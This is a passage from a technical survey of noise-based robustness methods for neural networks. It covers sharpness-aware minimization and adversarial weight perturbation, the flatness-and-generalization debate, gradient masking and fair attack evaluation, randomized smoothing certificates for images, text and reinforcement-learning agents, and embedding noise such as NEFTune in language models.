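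The perturbation $\hat\xi$ depends on the weights, so the exact derivative includes an extra term containing the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation, and including it made the results worse in an initial experiment. For small $\rho$ the omission does no harm, because the gradient at the moved weights is approximately $g+\rho Hg/\|g\|$, which is the gradient of $L+\rho\|g\|$.

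Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training on several image datasets. To make the comparison fair, they also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported its better result. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, SAM lowered a WideResNet's error from 18.8% to 16.5% and a PyramidNet's from 19.7% to 14.6%.

In these experiments, each processor computed its own perturbation from its part of the batch, which Foret and colleagues found worked better than sharing one perturbation across processors. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call the corresponding objective m-SAM, where $m$ is the number of examples that share a perturbation. SAM as used in practice therefore doesn't quite minimize the sharpness of the full training loss, which is one reason to be careful about attributing its success to flatness.

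### Perturbing weights and inputs together

SAM perturbs the weights but computes the loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, perturbs both. It extends adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. With $x'_k$ for the altered version of image $x_k$, the objective is

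$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\ \max_{\|x'_k-x_k\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta+v,\,x'_k,\,y_k),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for each layer } l.$$

The attack finds a separate change for each image, while a single weight change $v$ applies to all the images in a batch. The size of $v$ in each layer is set relative to that layer's weights. In the default version, ten gradient steps alter the images, one step alters the weights, and the network then learns from the altered images at the altered weights. Adversarial training already needs eleven gradient computations per update, so the additional one adds little computation. Wu and colleagues measured an overhead of about 8%.

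They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Under ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 52.8% about halfway through training and then fell to 44.4%, while accuracy on attacked *training* images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. With AWP, test accuracy under attack peaked at 55.4% and ended at 54.7%, so most of the benefit at the end of training came from preventing the decline. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes AWP's gain mainly to less robust overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations significantly lowered the best robustness reached.

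Wu and colleagues had to make random weight noise 200 times larger than AWP's perturbation to flatten the loss surface by a similar amount, and at that size the network could no longer learn properly.

Weight perturbation alone does not replace training on adversarial images. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, a ResNet50 trained with SAM still misclassified 90.4% of images altered by a simple one-step attack.

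### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

The usual explanation for these methods is that flat minima generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data. If the difference resembles a small sideways shift, a solution in the middle of a wide valley will still have a low loss, while one in a narrow valley may not. The same argument could apply to corrupted data, if corruption also shifts the surface only a little.

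Foret and colleagues offer a more formal argument. Under some technical conditions, with high probability over the choice of training set,

$$L_{\mathcal D}(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{\|\xi\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\xi)+h\!\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\right),$$

where $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the expected loss on new data and $h$ is an increasing function. This is weak support for the general claim. An upper bound can fall without the true loss falling, and because the form of $h$ depends heavily on the details of the proof, SAM replaces it with weight decay. The bound also covers only new data from the training distribution, so it does not apply to blurred photographs or misspelt text.

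Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which the two-weight loss illustrates. The points $(1,\,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ both have a product of 1 and a loss of zero, and they compute the same function for every input. At any such minimum the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The trace is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$. By this measure one network is fifty times sharper than the other, yet they make the same predictions on clean inputs and the same mistakes on corrupted ones.

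The problem extends beyond this example and the trace. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region fails differently, because rescaling makes that volume infinite for every minimum, so all minima appear equally flat.

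The objection applies to flatness as an explanation of how a function behaves on new inputs, but not when something disturbs the weights. At $(10,\,0.1)$, adding 0.1 to the second weight doubles the output and raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. At $(1,1)$, the worst change of the same length raises the loss only to 0.011. The two networks therefore differ in robustness on a device that adds noise of a fixed size to each weight.

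On this loss, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2-w_2^2$ constant, while SAM shrinks it and so moves the two weights towards equal magnitude. Some of the flatness SAM finds may therefore come from moving to different weights that represent the same function.

### Adaptive sharpness and ASAM

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Multiplying each $H_{ii}$ by $w_i^2$ before adding gives

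$$1\cdot1+1\cdot1=2\quad\text{at }(1,1),\qquad 100\cdot0.01+0.01\cdot100=2\quad\text{at }(10,\,0.1).$$

The two equivalent networks now have the same sharpness. Up to a constant factor, this sharpness equals the penalty that small multiplicative noise adds to the loss. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a related correction for whole layers, which multiplies the sharpness by the squared length of the layer's weight vector.

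Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turned the reply into a training method, adaptive sharpness-aware minimization. It follows from allowing a worst-case *multiplicative* change, as Trinh and colleagues showed when they connected it to DAMP. Let each weight change by a fraction $\xi_i$ of its own size, so that the new weights are $\theta+\theta\circ\xi$. The linear approximation gives

$$\max_{\|\xi\|_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\theta\circ\xi)\approx L(\theta)+\max_{\|\xi\|_2\le\rho}(\theta\circ g)\cdot\xi.$$

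By the same reasoning as for SAM, the best choice points along $\theta\circ g$. The fractions and the resulting change to the weights are

$$\hat\xi=\rho\,\frac{\theta\circ g}{\|\theta\circ g\|},\qquad \theta\circ\hat\xi=\rho\,\frac{\theta^2\circ g}{\|\theta\circ g\|}.$$

Like SAM, ASAM then computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. Its first-order penalty is $\rho\|\theta\circ g\|$, instead of SAM's $\rho\|g\|$. In the two-weight example with $\rho=0.1$, the worst multiplicative change increases both weights by about 7% and raises the loss to 0.011, whether the network is at $(1,1)$ or at $(10,\,0.1)$. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the weight sizes for numerical stability.

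Like DAMP, ASAM omits the perturbation factor, here $1+\hat\xi_i$, from each gradient entry. Trinh and colleagues drop it together with a term that requires the Hessian, although keeping the factor would add almost no computation. The omission matters less in ASAM because a worst-case perturbation does not average to zero.

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on training data, better than ordinary sharpness does. They varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate, and ranked the resulting networks by sharpness and by generalization gap. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

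### Evidence on whether flatness predicts performance

The high correlation did not hold up in broader tests. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in several collections of networks, including transformers and models fine-tuned after pretraining. It found no consistent evidence that flatter models generally had lower test error, or that at least the flattest ones did well.

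| Models | Relation on ordinary test data | Relation on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero, or flatter models worse | Near zero, or flatter models worse |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful relation | Flatter models worse |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | Correlation at most 0.04 | Correlation at most 0.04 |
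| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Flatter models better among those with the same augmentation, but no reliable relation overall | Unclear |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | None, or flatter models worse | Unclear |

The shifted data for the CIFAR-10 models were common image corruptions, so those two rows test most directly whether flatness predicts robustness to corruption. All of these networks had a training error of at most 1%, so measuring sharpness far from a minimum does not alone explain the weak relation.

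The learning rate, rather than flatness, may explain the CLIP result. CLIP learned from a much larger collection of images than ImageNet, and fine-tuning with a high learning rate changes more of what it learned. High learning rates also led to flatter solutions, so the flatter models may have done worse on sketches and unusual photographs because they had lost useful features. The result therefore does not show that flatness is harmful, since a training setting can affect both flatness and robustness and create a misleading correlation between them in either direction.

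The BERT comparison avoids that problem because the models differed only in their random seed. They had all learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On one part of HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts, their error ranged from about 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not identify which models would fail. BERT is old and small, but this is still useful evidence because the errors varied enough for a relation with sharpness to show.

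Andriushchenko and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to doubt that any single measure will work. They study a simple model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, which extends the two-weight example to many inputs. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. The two measures can therefore rank solutions differently. For example, the coefficients $(1,\,0)$ have lower average sharpness than $(0.6,\,0.6)$, at 1 compared with 1.2, but higher worst-case sharpness, at 1 compared with 0.6. Which measure predicts generalization better depends on the data, specifically on whether the true relation involves a few inputs or many.

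Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalization in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks generalized badly, and sharpness minimization also failed to find a solution that generalized. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks still generalized badly, but sharpness minimization found a solution that generalized well, so flatness alone could not explain why it worked.

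In their work on AWP, Wu and colleagues found that flatter loss surfaces went with a smaller gap between robustness on training and test images. But a small gap does not guarantee high test robustness, because robustness can be low on both sets. Their flattest network, which they had stopped training early, was not the most robust on test images because it had not learned the training images well enough.

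None of this contradicts the benefits Trinh and colleagues measured for SAM and ASAM on corrupted images. The evidence supports the training methods better than the usual explanation for them, and it gives little reason to choose a model by its sharpness.

### When the perturbation is too large

Experiments by Jacobson and colleagues on noise in the weights of trained networks show a limit to how much protection a larger $\rho$ gives. Their test noise had a standard deviation tied to the largest weight in each filter, so rescaling the weights couldn't reduce its effect. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at different levels of test noise.

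| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 80.3 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.8$ | 72.3 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 19.0 |
| Random weight noise, 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

Training with random noise worked best when the noise was stronger than in the test. Jacobson and colleagues had predicted that this might happen, based on a bound similar to SAM's, in which a larger training perturbation raises the loss term but lowers the term that depends on the size of the weights. SAM's best $\rho$, however, stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 regardless of the strength of the test noise, and at 0.8 SAM was worse than ordinary training everywhere.

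They attribute the failure to vanishing gradients. A worst-case perturbation with a large $\rho$ quickly pushes training into flat regions, where the small gradient can stall it before the loss is low. Random perturbation has the same effect, but much more weakly.

The two-weight loss shows how this can happen. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, but the network always outputs 0 and the loss is 0.5. From $(0.1,\,0.1)$, ordinary gradient descent increases both weights and eventually reaches $(1,1)$. SAM with $\rho=0.2$ first moves the weights uphill to about $(-0.04,\,-0.04)$. The gradient there points the opposite way, so the update makes both weights smaller and moves them back towards the flat point at $(0,0)$. With $\rho=0.1$, the update increases both weights, but by less than a third as much as ordinary gradient descent.

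Because the gradients were smallest early in training, Jacobson and colleagues tried starting with no perturbation and increasing it gradually. With this schedule, the best final $\rho$ for SAM rose from 0.3 to 1.0. At the strongest test noise, SAM's best accuracy improved from 53.6% to 60.2%, but random perturbation remained better, improving from 61.4% to 65.3%.

In simulations of analog chips, SAM with this schedule reached 80.8% accuracy on a memory device with small errors, compared with 79.0% for the best random perturbation setting. On a device with errors about ten times larger, random perturbation reached 74.3% and SAM reached at most 68.4%. The schedule did not help SAM on the noisier device. Accuracy with the schedule was 66.2%, but results varied enough between runs that the decline may not be real.

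The right perturbation size, $\rho$, also depends on the network. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) studies pruned image classifiers, which have had most of their weights removed. It reports that existing sharpness-aware methods gave these networks only limited protection against image corruption. The paper's method adjusts $\rho$ to keep the average absolute change about the same as more weights are pruned. With 80–90% of the weights removed, networks trained this way were reported to be more robust to corrupted images than those from the other pruning methods tested, and they kept their accuracy on clean images.

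## Testing and proving robustness gained from noise

A gradient-based attack on an image classifier computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. If the network still adds random noise at inference, this gradient differs from one call to the next. The attack may fail because it follows a poor gradient estimate, even though images that fool the network exist. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative.

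DAMP and SAM perturb weights only during training, so a finished network gives the same gradient every time for a given input, but gradient masking is still possible. If weight noise pushes hidden units towards being firmly on or off, as Murray and Edwards argued, the gradient through those units is close to zero and a gradient-based attack could stall.

### Averaging over the noise

An attacker can recover the signal by averaging. Write $f(x,z)$ for a network whose answer depends on the input $x$ and a random draw $z$. Instead of the gradient for one draw, the attacker uses

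$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_z\big[\ell(f(x,z),y)\big]\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x,z_t),y).$$

Many attacks use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and the noise in each draw has a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 draws raises it to 98%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this technique expectation over transformation. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

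One of the broken defences switched off random units while the network was in use, much like dropout. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. The strongest attack its inventors tried left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed attacking more of the random choices at once as computationally impossible. Averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%.

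Noise in the weights can create the same false appearance of robustness. Parametric noise injection adds Gaussian noise to the weights during both training and use, and learns the noise scale. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, combined this method with adversarial training on ImageNet. They attacked each network with ten gradient steps, restarted five times. The table gives percent accuracy under attack when all the weights in a layer share one noise scale. The averaged attack used 25 noise draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer.

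| Network | Largest pixel change | No weight noise | Weight noise, ordinary attack | Weight noise, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

Weight noise seems to help by up to ten points under the ordinary attack, but under the averaged attack the noisy networks do worse than the ones without noise. Popovic and colleagues trained each network once per setting, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same reversal appears in all sixteen of their comparisons, including those with noise on hidden layers.

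They don't explain why the noise did harm. Adversarial training also needs gradients to find its training images, so the noise may have weakened that search and left the network to learn from milder attacks. That would fit the network's higher accuracy on clean images.

Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
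- An attack without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds damaging inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted change does not make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list might be incomplete, but later researchers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Parametric noise injection shows none of the five signs, yet it fails once the attacker averages over the noise. The signs are useful for catching a bad evaluation, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defence works.

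### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test uses an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. For a noisy network, the attacker should know the distribution of the noise but not the particular values the network draws. It makes sense to increase the number of noise samples the attack uses until the network's accuracy stops falling, since 25 may be enough for one network and too few for another. A defence should get no credit for making an attack ten times slower, because that does not make the network more robust.

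A noisy network can answer correctly on one call and wrongly on the next, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. For the two random defences above, Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0% with the resizing defence and below 10% with the one that switched off units. Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. In a set of ten images, if one attack breaks images 1 and 2 and another breaks images 3 and 4, each attack alone leaves 80% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves 60%.

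Papers should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because either number alone can mislead readers. At the larger pixel change, weight noise raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 78.1% to 82.0% but lowered its accuracy under the averaged attack by 6.4 points.

The baseline should get as much computation and tuning as the new method, which is why Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run longer than SAM. If the new method calls the model many times for each answer, the baseline should get extra calls too, perhaps to take a majority vote. The comparison also needs several random seeds when the differences are as small as the one between DAMP and ASAM on the vision transformer.

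### Tests for text

Some attacks on text use gradients to decide which words to change, and gradient masking can mislead them. Others try an edit and see how the model's answer changes. These avoid the gradient problem but can try only a limited number of edits, so a low success rate may mean that the search was too short.

Typos are the easiest changes to generate, and random ones resemble what users actually type, but Gan and colleagues showed that testing with random typos misses the rare ones that do the most damage. Typos chosen to do damage cover those cases but can exaggerate the practical danger, because a spelling checker may remove them before the text reaches the model. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason to focus on changes to whole words.

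Paraphrases test whether a model responds to meaning instead of wording. But a paraphrase may change the meaning. If "the treatment may help" becomes "the treatment helps", a different answer could be correct. Human checks reduce this problem but make the test smaller and more expensive.

A changed instruction can do more damage than a changed example, because the same instruction applies to every example in a task. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. The tasks were judging grammar, matching answers to questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For each instruction, they searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most, leaving the names of the answer categories unchanged. Their measure is the fraction of accuracy lost:

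$$\text{drop rate}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}.$$

Llama 3 lost 19.2% of its accuracy on average, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 65%. Flan-T5 lost 5.9%. Replacing words reduced accuracy by 17.4% on average, compared with 7.7% for editing characters.

Some of this loss may reflect reasonable behaviour. One altered instruction asked for the "emotion" of a text instead of its "sentiment", which is a slightly different question. Agrawal and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when the altered instruction was less similar in meaning to the original. This measure of robustness therefore partly reflects how much the attack changed the task.

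Asking the model to correct the instruction before using it reduced the average loss by 41.7%, and any noise-based training method should have to beat this simple repair. Training the model to make hidden states similar for clean and altered instructions reduced the loss by 33.8%. Repeatedly applying a model fine-tuned to correct instructions reduced it the most, by 59.2%. That model was trained on altered texts from AdvGLUE and PromptBench, and the test instructions also came from PromptBench, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity.

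AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarially altered examples for standard language tasks. A fixed set makes it easy to compare models, but its attacks are not adaptive, meaning they were not designed against the model under test. A public test set may also end up in training data. A high score shows that the model handles those examples, but a new search might still find others that fool it.

Most of these tests score a single label. Longer answers are harder to judge, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out for summaries in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* After a small change to the prompt, a summary may keep almost all its wording but name the wrong person or reverse the conclusion, and a similarity score for the whole text would barely change. Their method splits the summaries from before and after the change at punctuation marks, matches the pieces, and trains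 the model to reduce the largest differences in meaning. This is an improvement, but each piece is still represented by an average over its tokens, so one wrong number in a long sentence could have little effect on the score.

Recent models thus remain sensitive to wording, but most of the evidence concerns small open models, such as Llama 3 8B from 2024. The results of Sadrieh and Štefánik are more recent, but they do not show how the largest current systems would behave.

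### Randomized smoothing

Tests can show that particular attacks failed, but not that others would fail too. Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee against every change to the input up to a certain size, whatever attack produces it. It adds noise to the input while the classifier is in use and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier

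$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

In words, $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often for noisy copies of $x$. Suppose $f$ chooses the winning class with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the inverse is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

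The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with what is known. An attack that adds $\delta$ to the input moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Among all classifiers that choose the winning class with probability $p$ at the old centre, the one that loses the most votes divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. At the new centre, its probability of choosing that class is

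$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, an attack of length 0.3 lowers the class's probability from 0.9 to no less than 0.75. At length 0.64 the bound falls to 0.5, so the class might lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about $f$.

The argument applies only when the noise is added to the input, because changing the input then just moves the centre of the noise. Changing the input doesn't shift noise in the weights this way, so a network with noisy weights gets no such guarantee, even if its answer is also decided by a vote over many draws. Training with noise doesn't provide the guarantee either, but it does help the classifier label noisy copies correctly, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with Gaussian noise.

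The noise is far larger than the attack it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of about 194. The certified change in the example is about 300 times shorter, with a length of 0.64.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly, with a guarantee that holds out to the stated radius.

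| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

At a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each, or a single pixel by the full 255. Protecting against even these small changes greatly reduces clean accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-50s that Trinh and colleagues trained classified about 76% of clean images correctly.

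The results cover 500 test images. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate took 110 seconds and had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.99993, and the largest certifiable radius is about $3.8\sigma$.

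Giving an answer without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies and $\sigma=0.25$, an answer took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%. The classifier declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for only 1%. An attacker could make the vote close, which would produce refusals instead of wrong answers.

### Guarantees for text

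Gaussian smoothing doesn't transfer directly to text because an attacker replaces whole words. The replacement may be far from the original in embedding space, and a distance between vectors doesn't tell a user which edits are safe. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, therefore use random word substitutions as the noise. Their method has four steps:

1. Define a table of synonyms from which the attacker may choose.
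2. Give each word a larger set of possible random replacements.
3. Replace every word in the text at random from its set, classify the result, and repeat 5,000 times.
4. Check whether the winning class leads by enough to survive any permitted substitutions.

The required lead depends on how much the replacement sets overlap. Suppose the attacker swaps "good" for "fine". The random draw at that position now comes from the set for "fine". If the two sets have 90% of their words in common, the swap can change each class's share of the vote by at most 0.1. For several words, one multiplies the overlaps. With $q_i$ for the smallest overlap that any synonym of word $i$ can produce, each share can change by at most

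$$q=1-\prod_i q_i,$$

and the certificate holds if the winning class leads by more than $2q$, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

For two words with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95, $q$ is 0.145. A vote of 80% to 20% is safe because its lead of 0.6 exceeds the required 0.29. For ten words with overlaps of 0.9 each, $q$ is 0.65, and the required lead of 1.3 is impossible.

Certifying a long review therefore requires overlaps very close to 1. Ye and colleagues achieve this by linking synonyms into chains. If a word's chain leads to fewer than $K$ words in total, all the words in that group have the same replacement set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the noisy copies. A larger $K$ covers more groups but also permits stranger replacements. The table shows this trade-off for a small convolutional network on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

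| $K$ | Accuracy on clean text (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

With BERT as the classifier, certified accuracy reached 87.35%, even if the attacker could replace every word. An ordinary BERT classified 91% of clean reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under one word-swapping attack. The guarantee covers only synonyms in the table, so it does not apply to typos, added words or synonyms missing from the table. Certified accuracy also varied with the task, and the convolutional network reached only 24.9% on Amazon reviews with five possible labels.

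Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to other edits by giving each its own kind of noise. For synonyms, they replace words at random but choose closer synonyms more often. For deletions, they randomly set some embeddings to zero. For insertions, they shuffle the words and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings. For reordering, they shuffle words within groups of $\lambda$ positions, which gives a radius of

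$$\lambda\,(p_A-p_B),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading classes. They measure a change in word order by adding up how far each word moves. With groups of ten and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 8. Swapping two neighbours uses 2 of this, so the certificate permits four such swaps. Moving the last word of a ten-word sentence to the front uses 18, because all the other words move as well, so the certificate doesn't cover that single edit.

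Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news topics and on Amazon and IMDB reviews, using BERT and an older recurrent network. As the reordering example shows, judging what this figure means in practice requires knowing which edits the radius permits.

Both methods cover classification, where votes are split among a few labels. A chatbot's long answers will rarely be identical across noisy prompts, so there may be no majority to certify. Voting can still work for short answers. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the loss from altered instructions by 33.3% by voting over several rewritten versions, though without a guarantee. Another of their methods, inspired by smoothing, replaced important words to make the instruction more predictable to a language model. It increased the loss by 16.3%, so borrowing from smoothing without the vote and the proof may provide no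 protection.

### Guarantees for agents

An attacker who alters an agent's observations can learn from each action the agent takes. Suppose the agent adds Gaussian noise to its observations. Its first action reveals something about the first noise draw, and the attacker can use this to decide how to alter the second observation. The two noisy observations together then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution with a shifted centre, so the proof for images does not apply.

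Earlier methods certified each action separately. If no permitted change could alter any action, the return was safe too. But this guarantee fails if any action might change, even an unimportant one. In the video game Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way usually matters little while the ball is travelling away from it.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward instead. The attacker may change the observation at step $t$ by $\epsilon_t$, and may use everything that has happened so far to choose it, as long as

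$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|^2}\le B.$$

The attacker can save most of this budget for critical moments, such as when the ball approaches the paddle. Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst case is nevertheless no worse than spending the whole budget on one number in the first observation. That reduces the problem to a single shift of length $B$. If the return reaches some threshold with probability $p$ without an attack, it does so under attack with probability at least

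$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is the same expression as for images, but it applies to a whole episode. For example, in a game that pays 0, 1 or 2 points, an agent that isn't under attack might get at least 1 point with probability 0.9 and 2 points with probability 0.7, for an average of 1.6. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $B=0.3$, the probabilities under attack are at least 0.75 and 0.47, which add up to a guaranteed average of at least 1.22. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes using optimization to find a lower bound on the average directly, instead of using separate thresholds.

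Kumar and colleagues tested their method on the Atari games Pong and Freeway and on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. For Pong and the pole, the method guaranteed a higher average score under any permitted attack than an undefended agent achieved under a practical attack.

The budget covers the whole episode, so the protection at each step can be very small. An attacker who spreads $B=0.3$ evenly over 200 steps can change each observation by only 0.02. A persistent sensor fault could easily exceed that. The guarantee covers only changes to observations, so it does not apply if the robot's mass or the floor's friction changes.

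Smoothing a policy adds little computation while the agent is acting, because each step needs only one noisy observation and one call to the network, with no vote. Certification takes more work because estimating $p$ requires many complete episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator but slow and expensive on a physical robot.

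## Noise in the embeddings and hidden layers of language models

Tokens are discrete, so a small gradient step on the text itself has no meaning. Methods for language models therefore add noise to the embeddings. Let $e$ be the embeddings of a whole text and $\delta$ the noise. The gradient $\nabla_e\ell$ measures how the loss $\ell$ responds to small changes in each number in $e$, and the rest of the network can process $e+\delta$ just as it processes $e$.

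Almost none of these changed embeddings match a token's embedding. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. At each position, a user can input only these 32,000 vectors, and a small region around one of them normally contains no other token's embedding. A model could therefore work correctly for every vector in the region around "card" and still fail on "cards".

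Typing errors cause a further problem, because many of them change the number of tokens. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) give the example of "reactivate", which is a single token in their tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). With a small misspelling, the word becomes three tokens, "react", "via" and "te". The misspelled text has two more embeddings than the original, so no $\delta$ added to the original embeddings can reproduce it.

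Since users send words and not vectors, tolerating embedding noise has no practical value in itself. Training with this noise could still help in two ways. It may make the output less sensitive to real edits, which would narrow the performance gap between clean and altered text. It may also act as a general regularizer that improves the model on all text. Comparing the gains on clean and altered text helps tell these effects apart.

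### Random noise: NEFTune

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned language models on instructions and answers while adding fresh random noise to the embeddings at every training step. For a text of $L$ tokens with embeddings of $d$ numbers each, the noisy embeddings are

$$e'=e+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u,\qquad u_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-1,1),$$

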